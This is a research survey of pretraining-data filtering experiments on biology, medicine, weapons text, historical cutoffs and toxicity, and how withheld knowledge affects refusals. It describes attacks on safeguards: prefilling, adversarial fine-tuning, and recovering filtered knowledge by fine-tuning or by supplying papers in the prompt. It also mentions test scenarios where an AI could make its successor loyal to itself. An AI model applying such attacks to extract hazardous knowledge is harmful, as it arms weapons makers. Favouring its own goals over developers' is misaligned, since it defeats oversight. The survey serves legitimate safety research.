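# Controlled pretraining experiments that withhold domains to test how safety behavior generalizes

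## What it means to withhold a domain from pretraining

In controlled pretraining experiments, researchers train language models from scratch on text they have chosen, leave a subject out of that text, and then test how the models behave when a user raises it. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples, but no set of examples covers every kind of harm, so they rely on the model to generalize to requests the examples left out. Whether it does is hard to test in a model trained on a large part of the public internet, but easier in a small model when the researchers have all of its training text.

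### The stages of training

In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, the corpus, most of it from the web. *Midtraining*, or annealing to some researchers, is a short late part of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. *Post-training* then turns the pretrained model into an assistant by having it imitate sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and learn to prefer the better of two answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Its training recipe, for example, used 500 billion tokens of web text, 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, then about 4 billion tokens of conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers.

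Safety training means any training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise act as its developers intend. Most of it happens in post-training, where some of the sample conversations pair a harmful request with a *refusal*, a reply that declines to help. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, of which about 150,000 were safety examples. Safety training can also happen earlier, as when Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put refusals into the pretraining corpus in *Safety Pretraining*.

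A domain that experimenters delete from the pretraining web text can reappear in midtraining, when developers often raise the share of specialised material. It therefore counts as withheld only if it is absent from the data for both stages.

### Attack success rate

Models with ordinary safety training reliably refuse a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, because the training set contains similar requests. Researchers therefore test safety with attacks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack.

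The figure means little unless one knows which attack was used. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, rank common attacks by how hard they are to withstand. An attacker can search for wording that makes the model comply instead of refusing. A prefilling attack usually works better: the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer ("Sure, here is"), and the model continues from there. Further training is the hardest to resist. It may use harmful instructions with harmful answers (adversarial fine-tuning) or harmless material (benign fine-tuning), which can weaken refusals by accident.

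Counting successful attacks also takes care, particularly on a subject withheld from pretraining. A program can search for stock refusal phrases and count every other reply as a success, or a second model can judge whether the reply was harmful. Li and colleagues report both figures for their larger models. If a model with no chemistry in its corpus answers a request for a nerve agent with useless instructions, the first method counts a success even though the attacker has gained nothing. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a sound test also includes harmless questions and checks that the model answers them.

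### Why tests on frontier models fall short

If a leading commercial model refuses a harmful request that a tester has never seen before, the tester can't tell whether the request was also new to the model. The model may have applied a general rule to an unfamiliar case, or its training data may have included thousands of pages on the subject, some showing people refusing that same request.

Outsiders cannot tell these apart because they don't know what is in the corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, identifies data as the area where they are least transparent, as the 2023 and 2024 editions did. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how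 much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

Developers can at least search their own corpora, but training the model again without one subject is expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. Each run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100-hours, or about one twelve-thousandth as many. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. Even in that budget, another full-sized run for each subject someone wants removed would be a large expense.

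Removing a subject after pretraining, which researchers call machine unlearning, would take less compute than pretraining a model without it. But Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that current unlearning techniques fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model, so a model that has unlearned medicine is a poor substitute for one that never trained on it.

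### The matched comparison

Researchers can instead use models small enough to train several times. They train two models with the same architecture (internal layout and size) on the same number of tokens and give both the same post-training, so that only the corpus differs. If the models behave differently, the difference in the corpus is the likely cause.

Removing documents shortens the corpus, so researchers must fill the gap to train filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology, which can help weapons makers as well as doctors, and repeated part of the remaining text to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues used a filter for text about AI that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so they trained their filtered model on 453.5 billion distinct tokens and used repeats for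 the rest of the 500 billion. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore differ in what fills the gap as well as in what was removed. The choice of replacement text can matter because removing virology may also remove a good deal of ordinary science. In one variant, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap in midtraining with scientific documents that had passed a closer check.

The match is looser in some other comparisons. Two of the models in Tice and colleagues' study received the full corpus plus about 1% more text. Li and colleagues' method changes both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning conversations, so a comparison with their baseline tests the two changes together. Two training runs on identical text can also produce somewhat different models by chance. Tice and colleagues' error bars reflect eight formats of the test questions but do not include this variation between runs.

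### Four cases

A matched pair of models fixes the pretraining data but not the safety training data. A domain is *withheld* if the pretraining corpus lacks its text, and *covered* if the safety training contains examples from it. A domain can be both. For example, experimenters can delete every medical document from the pretraining corpus and still train the model later to refuse medical questions.

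An invented example shows why both properties matter. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that gives no professional advice. The developer pretrains two models on a corpus that includes medicine and two on the same corpus without it. In each pair, one model's refusal training uses medical questions, and the other's uses only legal and financial ones. Testers then ask all four models how much of a particular heart drug a patient can safely take, a question that appears in none of the training sets.

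| | Safety training includes medical questions | Safety training has only legal and financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicine in the corpus** | A refusal shows that the model applies a practised rule to a new question. | A refusal shows that the model applies the rule to a subject it has read about but never practised refusing. |
| **Medicine removed** | A refusal shows that the model can learn to decline a subject it has not read about. | A refusal shows that the model applies the rule to a subject missing from both stages. |

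The model trained on medical text in pretraining and on medical questions in safety training provides the weakest evidence of generalization. Its refusal shows that the safety training worked and still holds when the wording changes. A commercial assistant has probably also been trained on most well-known harms in both stages.

Suppose a model sees medical text in pretraining but is fine-tuned to refuse using only legal and financial examples. If it then refuses a medical request, that is partly generalization. But many web pages decline to give medical advice and tell the reader to see a doctor, so the model may have learned the refusal in pretraining, and the legal and financial examples may only have triggered it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses a similar design. The harmful prompts in one of its training sets concerned harassment, and the test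 prompts concerned chemical and biological harm. Two AI judges screened 700 candidate training prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged 2, which the researchers removed before choosing 500 for training. This screening covered only the fine-tuning prompts, so if the underlying model was pretrained on ordinary web text, as most are, it had already seen plenty of chemistry and biology.

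Removing medicine from the pretraining corpus and then teaching the model to refuse medical questions tests whether a model can learn to decline questions about a subject it was not pretrained on. This matters to developers, who might delete weapons research from a corpus and still want refusals as a second safeguard. If the model does refuse, it may have learned to recognize medical questions, or it may have learned to decline anything that looks unfamiliar.

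The strict test of generalization uses a model that saw neither medical text in pretraining nor medical refusals in safety training. If it refuses a medical question, it may have learned a rule as broad as "leave professional advice to professionals" from the legal and financial examples. Unfamiliar words alone could also trigger a refusal, so as a control the experimenters could withhold a harmless subject, such as beekeeping, and check that the model still tries to answer questions about it. If the model answers the heart-drug question, the answer will very likely be wrong, so the test has to count the attempt rather than judge the quality of the advice. The result also depends on how completely medicine was withheld, since filters let some text through and the test question itself contains a little medical information.

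Most published studies fill the other cells.

### What experimenters change and what they measure

Besides removing text from a corpus, experimenters also keep harmful text but tag it, have another model rewrite it in a safer form, or add text such as refusals, moral lessons or accounts of AI systems behaving well. Tagging and rewriting do not withhold a domain. For example, Maini and colleagues' system turned a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation between a child and a parent about racism. A model trained on that conversation still learns about lynching, but in a different context.

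*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering training data effective against "some undesired capabilities", but safety tests also measure more than capabilities. Researchers distinguish *knowledge*, what a model knows, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. O'Brien and colleagues describe scientific knowledge as precise and drawn from a small subset of the training documents, whereas a propensity such as toxicity, or a readiness to attempt harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. A model that lacks medical knowledge may therefore still try to prescribe treatment.

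These experiments measure different things. To test knowledge, researchers give the model exam questions or measure how well it predicts text on the subject. To test refusal, they count how often it answers requests it should decline. Some also test broader conduct. Tice and colleagues used 4,174 short scenarios, each of which offers an AI system an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the system is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own.

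The main studies combine these choices in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology and measured knowledge in models without chat training. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, by whole documents or by single tokens, from the corpora of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then taught the largest to refuse medical questions, so medicine was withheld from pretraining but covered by refusal training. They used medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They deleted statements identifying a drug that causes a given harm from the corpus of a 135-million-parameter model, but still taught the model to refuse requests for that information. Maini and colleagues filtered, rewrote, tagged and added text for a model with 1.7 billion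 parameters. Korbak and colleagues (2023) had earlier conditioned pretraining on human preference scores. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of toxic text in the corpora of models with about a billion parameters.

Tice and colleagues removed text about AI systems from one pretraining corpus, added such text to others, and measured the resulting models' conduct, not their refusals. Their filtered model comes nearest to the case in which a domain is missing from both pretraining and post-training. Its post-training safety examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while the test scenarios dealt with matters like deception and power-seeking. The domain was not completely missing, because the filter kept basic facts about AI and, since it targeted only text about AI, left in nearly everything people have written about human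 deceit and ambition.

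## How completely a domain can be kept out of a model

Experimenters who say that a model never saw a domain usually mean that they removed every document their filter flagged, but the filter may have missed some text on the subject. A low score on a test of the subject doesn't prove that the model never saw it, because a small model can do badly for many reasons. Supporting the claim requires checking both the corpus and the finished model, and studies differ considerably in how thoroughly they do either.

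### A filter for dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without the background knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. Experts designed the questions to be harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. The benchmark also includes 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, including papers used to write the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had labelled examples of what they wanted to remove, which a developer worried about a less studied danger might not have.

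Their pipeline starts with a blocklist of suspicious terms. They used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers and then check each term again for relevance to biological risk. After dropping terms that were too common in general biology, they kept 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses" (the family that contains Ebola), but also fairly ordinary terms like "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A program then searched about 410 million pretraining documents and flagged the 8.42% that contained at least two of the terms.

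The researchers tested the blocklist on labeled papers and web documents. It caught 98% of the documents on the target subjects (its *recall*), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target (its *precision*), so it also caught much harmless text. The 2% it missed may matter too, because if just 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents dealt with these subjects, a filter with that recall would leave about 80,000 of them in the corpus.

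Documents that the blocklist flags can then go to a classifier, which is more discriminating and estimates the probability that each one is on target. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model better suited to sorting text than to writing it, on 198,184 labelled documents. Scientific papers look little like most web pages, so they also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Even the version of the whole pipeline that used the most compute needed less than 1% as much as training the model.

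The amount of text the pipeline removes depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. The researchers usually discarded a document if the classifier gave any part of it a probability above 0.0105. With a threshold of 0.5, the blocklist and classifier together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A milder version used the blocklist alone on the pretraining documents and both stages on the midtraining documents, where it removed 4.96%.

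Filtering the midtraining text was important because nearly a quarter of it came from a collection of academic papers. The researchers had raised the share of science in that text so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio and serve as a baseline.

### Testing for missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP-Bio questions can often be answered correctly without knowing the subject, so a low score doesn't reliably show ignorance. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, the models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time.

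The researchers therefore made two corrected sets. The first excludes the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which leaves 868. The second contains the 1,076 questions that suit a *cloze* format. Testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice, so the model never sees the options side by side.

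| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Corrected multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| *Random guessing* | | 25% | 25% | 25% |

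The filtered models do about as well as random guessing on the cloze questions, but they score well above chance on multiple choice, roughly halfway between guessing and the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which could explain the difference, but leftover knowledge of biology could explain it too.

One of their failed experiments supports the idea that the model's scores come partly from exploiting patterns in the questions. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false content, then mixed the results into the midtraining text. They expected the misinformation to lower scores further, but it often raised them. The false content couldn't have taught the model correct biology, so the researchers speculate that biological-sounding text was enough to help it exploit those patterns.

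Filtering might also have removed exam-like text, leaving the filtered model with less training on the format. To test this, the researchers trained both an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 extra documents of multiple-choice questions, which they had screened with the blocklist. Each model gained about two points on the corrected set, and the gap between them remained.

A more serious limit is that the unfiltered model didn't know much. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the original questions, and it scored 11 points above guessing on the cloze set. The experiment therefore shows that filtering removed nearly all of a modest amount of knowledge. Filtering had little effect on broader knowledge. The strictest filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by less than two points, and the milder one barely changed it.

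### What brings the knowledge back

Someone who can download a model can also train it further. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on two passes through the 24,453 target papers, which took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. This is a demanding test because the exam questions came from the same body of papers.

Every model's score rose, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. In a summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness because they don't expect filtering to hold up against unlimited good data. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, to the unfiltered model. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers restored its score. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit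 breaking, but it did not restore any of the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of what the models had already trained on, and each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good training material, and note that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, filtering does more to stop an amateur than a specialist who already has the literature.

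A filtered model can use withheld information without further training if the text is supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of one target paper. The filtered models scored close to random guessing without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Filtering had removed facts about dangerous biology but left the models enough general science and reading ability to understand a passage on the subject.

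This matters for any model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little if the facts are easy to find. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied passage, and it combined well with filtering in several other tests. But none of the defenses they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

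### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried a similar approach on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They pretrained matched pairs of models, with and without filtering. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so it had as many examples as the unfiltered corpus without repeating text.

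At their chosen setting, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. They found no significant drop on MMLU, computer code or ordinary prose. By the same calculation, the two main filters of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42% and 50% of the above-chance score on their corrected multiple-choice questions, though the models and questions differ.

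Two-thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained. However, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% is lower than the score someone could get on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. At that level, a difference of a few points might reflect a change in how the model selects answers as easily as a change in its knowledge.

The study's comparison of filters may be its most useful part. Chen and colleagues graded their classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag, which scored 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried combining the two. A model pretrained on the resulting data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one pretrained on unfiltered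 data.

The researchers suspect that their test documents were the problem, because they generated them with a language model and real web pages may look quite different. A filter's high score on sample documents is weak evidence that a domain is gone, and only pretraining a model on the filtered text shows whether the filter worked. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to measure how much of the lost knowledge someone could recover through fine-tuning or prompting.

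### Filtering single tokens

Document filters miss a domain that appears only in fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on English documents, but some of them quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model picked up some basic French. A document filter could have prevented this only by discarding many pages of good English to remove a few words of French.

Rathi and Radford therefore labeled individual tokens. They wanted to remove medicine but keep nearby subjects such as biology. No large dataset had every token labeled as medical or non-medical, so they first had to create one.

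Rathi and Radford started with a *sparse autoencoder* that Google had released for its Gemma 2 9B model. This tool breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of content. They had Claude models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, which left 600 after a quality check. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Then they extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them even weakly, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. This last step lets the label cover the whole of "insert the catheter", where a keyword search might catch only "catheter".

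Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would take a lot of compute, so they used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less. It uses the words on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. On held-out educational web pages, it reached an F1 of 0.894.

They then tried two ways of withholding the flagged tokens. Training normally adjusts the model according to how wrong its prediction of each token was. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the text but skips this adjustment for them. In "the nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", the model uses the medical phrase as context while learning to predict "before lunch", but is never trained to produce the phrase itself. *Removal* replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never reaches the model. Loss masking keeps sentences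 coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words from using them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford varied how much text they filtered, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters on the results. When token filtering and document filtering reduced skill at predicting medical text equally, token filtering preserved more skill in biology. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, they calculated the *compute slowdown*, which is how many times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

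The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing or entrance exams. A Claude model also rated the models' answers to ordinary health questions. It rated the token-filtered models' answers three to four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and at least ten times less correct. One filtered model called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

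Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone machine unlearning, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. That is a much weaker result for document filtering than that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models outlasted post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The two studies measured recovery differently, one by the prediction of medical text and the other by exam questions. Medicine is also a broader subject than dual-use biology, and fragments of it probably appear in far more pages about other subjects.

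### What label errors cost

The token classifier's labels still differed from the sparse autoencoder's on 11% of tokens, and the autoencoder's labels also contained mistakes. To test how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained new models on the resulting data. When errors were rare, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Further errors made little difference once most of the benefit was gone.

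A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging anything that looks even faintly medical. This removes nearly all the medical text along with much other text, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. O'Brien and colleagues used the same reasoning to set their threshold near 1%. However, more aggressive filtering made Rathi and Radford's models somewhat worse at everything.

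Good labels may take less work than the sparse-autoencoder method requires. Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token its passage's label. The resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse than those trained on sparse-autoencoder labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels also outperformed that classifier, but document classifiers trained the same way did not.

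Even if the classifiers labeled every medical passage correctly, removing those passages might not keep all medical knowledge and skill out of a model. Text with no medical content may still contribute to medical skill, and a model may infer a missing fact from the facts that remain.

### Withholding everything after a date

Training only on text written up to a certain year should exclude every later subject without a list of terms. Historians and social scientists want such models because the training text of modern ones reveals how events turned out. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on text up to 1930.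 In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian claim that their model "cannot know" about the aeroplane, rather than pretending to be ignorant of it. When they asked about a computer, the model described something like a "hypertrophied lung". This is striking evidence of isolation, but it is only one answer about one invention.

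Luo and colleagues ran a broader test using historical events from Wikipedia. They described each event to the models and asked what it was and when it took place. A modern model graded 1,744 answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information not given in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the correct information. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that later text leaked into the training data.

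| Model | Last year of text | Correct on earlier events (strict / relaxed) | Correct on later events (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| talkie, after instruction tuning | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

TimeCapsule showed no knowledge of later events, but this is uninformative because it could hardly answer anything about earlier ones either. The test reveals leakage only in models that can recall their training data. Talkie can, and its leakage rate is low, at below 1%, but not zero. Luo and colleagues also report that talkie correctly names the American president of 1936.

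### How later text gets in

Scans of old books contain plenty of recent text, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, and web addresses added during digitisation. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google". They wrote rules to remove such material, but found that TypewriterLM could still make correct statements about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list a long-running series under the year of its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be misdated to the Victorian era.

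Classical Chinese texts are harder still because open collections give no publication dates. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model only on works from before 1840 and at first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644 except some scattered nineteenth- and twentieth-century material.

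Liu then had a language model date each book, deleted suspicious paragraphs and trained a new model with 983 million parameters. Liu also searched the cleaned corpus for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, and still found at least four books from after 1840 and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. Yet the trained model behaved much as a model with a working cutoff should. Relative to a modern model's, its surprisal was about 38% higher on accounts of events after 1840 than on accounts of events up to 1820, and Liu's tests on the model did not reveal the late text.

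The biology filter could likewise have missed a fair number of virology papers. The model could still score near chance on the 1,076 cloze questions if it learned too little from those papers to affect its answers. A low score is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what was in its training data.

Post-training can introduce later text even when the pretraining corpus is clean. The sample conversations normally come from modern people or language models, and text that a modern model writes in an old style still contains modern assumptions. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built their sample answers from passages printed before 1913. A program rejected any answer that used a word absent from its source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They produced 287,860 examples this way. Some modern influence remains, since Claude wrote the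 questions for the first thousand and a modern model helped select the examples.

Talkie's developers used feedback from a modern AI system in post-training. Under the relaxed standard, talkie gave correct information for 0.3% of later events before instruction tuning and 0.9% afterwards. Its score on earlier events also rose, from 8.8% to 53.3%, so the tuning may have made it better at reporting information already in the model rather than leaking new information into it.

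### Safety tests on models trained on old text

Nobody appears to have tested how models with a historical cutoff handle harmful requests. Luo and colleagues measured language skills, instruction following and leakage. They warn that TypewriterLM may produce content modern readers find offensive, and plan to add safeguards to future releases. Grigorian and Yaghoobian, however, want historical models to preserve the prejudices of their period for study, and regard modern safety filters as a form of historical revisionism.

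These models could be useful for testing the strict kind of generalization, in which a domain is absent from both pretraining and safety training. A corpus that ends in 1913 has nothing on computer hacking or genetic engineering, though it does cover poisons and explosives. More than 10,000 of TimeCapsule's documents are medical texts. An experimenter could train TypewriterLM to refuse requests about poisoning, then explain in plain period English what a computer is and ask for help breaking into one.

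The refusals would also have to come from old text. A few thousand refusals by a modern assistant would bring in present-day ideas about what an assistant should decline, and Luo and colleagues note that modern values are harder to detect in a model than modern facts. Someone can find a leaked date by asking about the event, but to find a leaked value they have to think of the right question and judge whether the answer belongs to 1913.

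## Whether a model must have seen harmful text to refuse it

A developer who removes a dangerous subject from a pretraining corpus usually still wants the model to refuse questions about it. Some researchers think the removal makes this harder, because a model that has seen no harmful text may fail to recognize a harmful request. Rathi and Radford credit this idea to a 2021 essay by J. Wu on training antiracist models. Experiments with toxic language have since supported it, but Rathi and Radford's experiment with medicine largely contradicted it.

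### The argument from recognition

A useful model must be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so that it can refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. According to one argument against filtering pretraining data, a model learns to do this by training on examples of harmful text. If so, removing those examples should make the model harder to control later than an unfiltered one.

Both premises are open to doubt. A model could refuse harmful requests without recognizing the harm, simply by declining every question outside the subjects it knows. The examples also need not come from pretraining, because safety training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and that may be enough. The argument works only if pretraining on harmful text teaches something that later safety training can't teach equally well.

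In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues give a reason to think a model must have seen harmful text to refuse it. Earlier work had found that post-training bypasses a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text but leaves them in place. If post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they reason, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge in pretraining, so that the model can detect toxicity in its own output. They add that people often say toxic things unintentionally because they don't know the many forms toxicity can take.

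### Earlier evidence on toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues had already studied how a corpus's age, sources and filtering affect the resulting model. They concluded that a developer may have to choose between a model that is better at identifying toxic text and one that generates less of it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of these data choices but did not eliminate them. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that filtering out toxic text also hurt performance on most kinds of question answering.

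This supports the premise that exposure to harmful text helps a model recognize it. It doesn't show that developers can use better recognition to improve the model's behavior, and a model that is good at spotting insults but also produces more of them is not obviously safer. Li and colleagues tested whether post-training could make use of the better recognition.

### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

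Li and colleagues began with a theory of how neural networks store concepts. A language model seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and pushing the model along one also moves it along any that overlap with it. Trying to make a model less toxic might therefore make it worse at something unrelated.

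They defined the *entanglement* of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. Entanglement is 0 if $v_i$ is at right angles to all the other concept vectors, and 1 if it is identical or exactly opposite to one of them.

Li and colleagues then trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences. Three random processes generated the sequences, each contributing four patterns, so the network had to fit 12 patterns into four-dimensional activations. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap is always at least 0.43. They varied how much data one of the processes contributed and trained ten networks for each amount. When that process was rare, its patterns were more entangled than the other processes'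 patterns. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the ordinary level of about 0.8.

If toxicity is a rare concept in a clean corpus, it may be similarly entangled with common concepts. But the small networks were not trained on language, so this result motivated the main experiment more than it provided evidence about toxicity.

### Varying the dose of toxic text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. They trained it on a mix of C4, a collection of web pages cleaned of most toxic material, and posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total training text grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture with different random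 seeds, which partly guards against chance differences between runs.

All the models trained on the same amount of clean text, so none did badly for lack of it. But the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, by up to 28%, and longer training could help a model regardless of what the extra text contains. This is somewhat less of a concern because the model with 10% toxic text predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the clean model did. C4's filters also let some toxic text through, so the experiment compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, rather than none with some.

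Li and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations, to test how clearly the models represented toxicity. They took 8,960 passages from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups that people had labeled as toxic or not. For each attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the text), they trained a probe on four-fifths of the passages and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was higher for the model trained with 25% toxic text than for the one trained only on clean text (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points).

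The average gain of about one point is small, but the best heads matter more here because the method Li and colleagues later used to suppress toxicity acts only on those. The model trained with toxic text had more heads with high accuracy. In a related test, the researchers fitted probes for toxicity and listed the 50 tokens whose vectors were closest to the best probe's direction. About 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 6 in the clean model.

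### Whether the toxicity is easier to remove

The researchers' main method for suppressing toxicity was *inference-time intervention*, a form of steering. They used a probe to find the direction in an attention head's activations that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then shifted the activations away from toxicity as the model wrote. They steered the 30 best heads at three strengths. They also tried prompting the model for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

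The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API, an automated rater, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. To check for damage to general ability, the researchers also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which is how badly it predicted that text.

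| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: clean / 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean / 10% toxic | Loss: clean / 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
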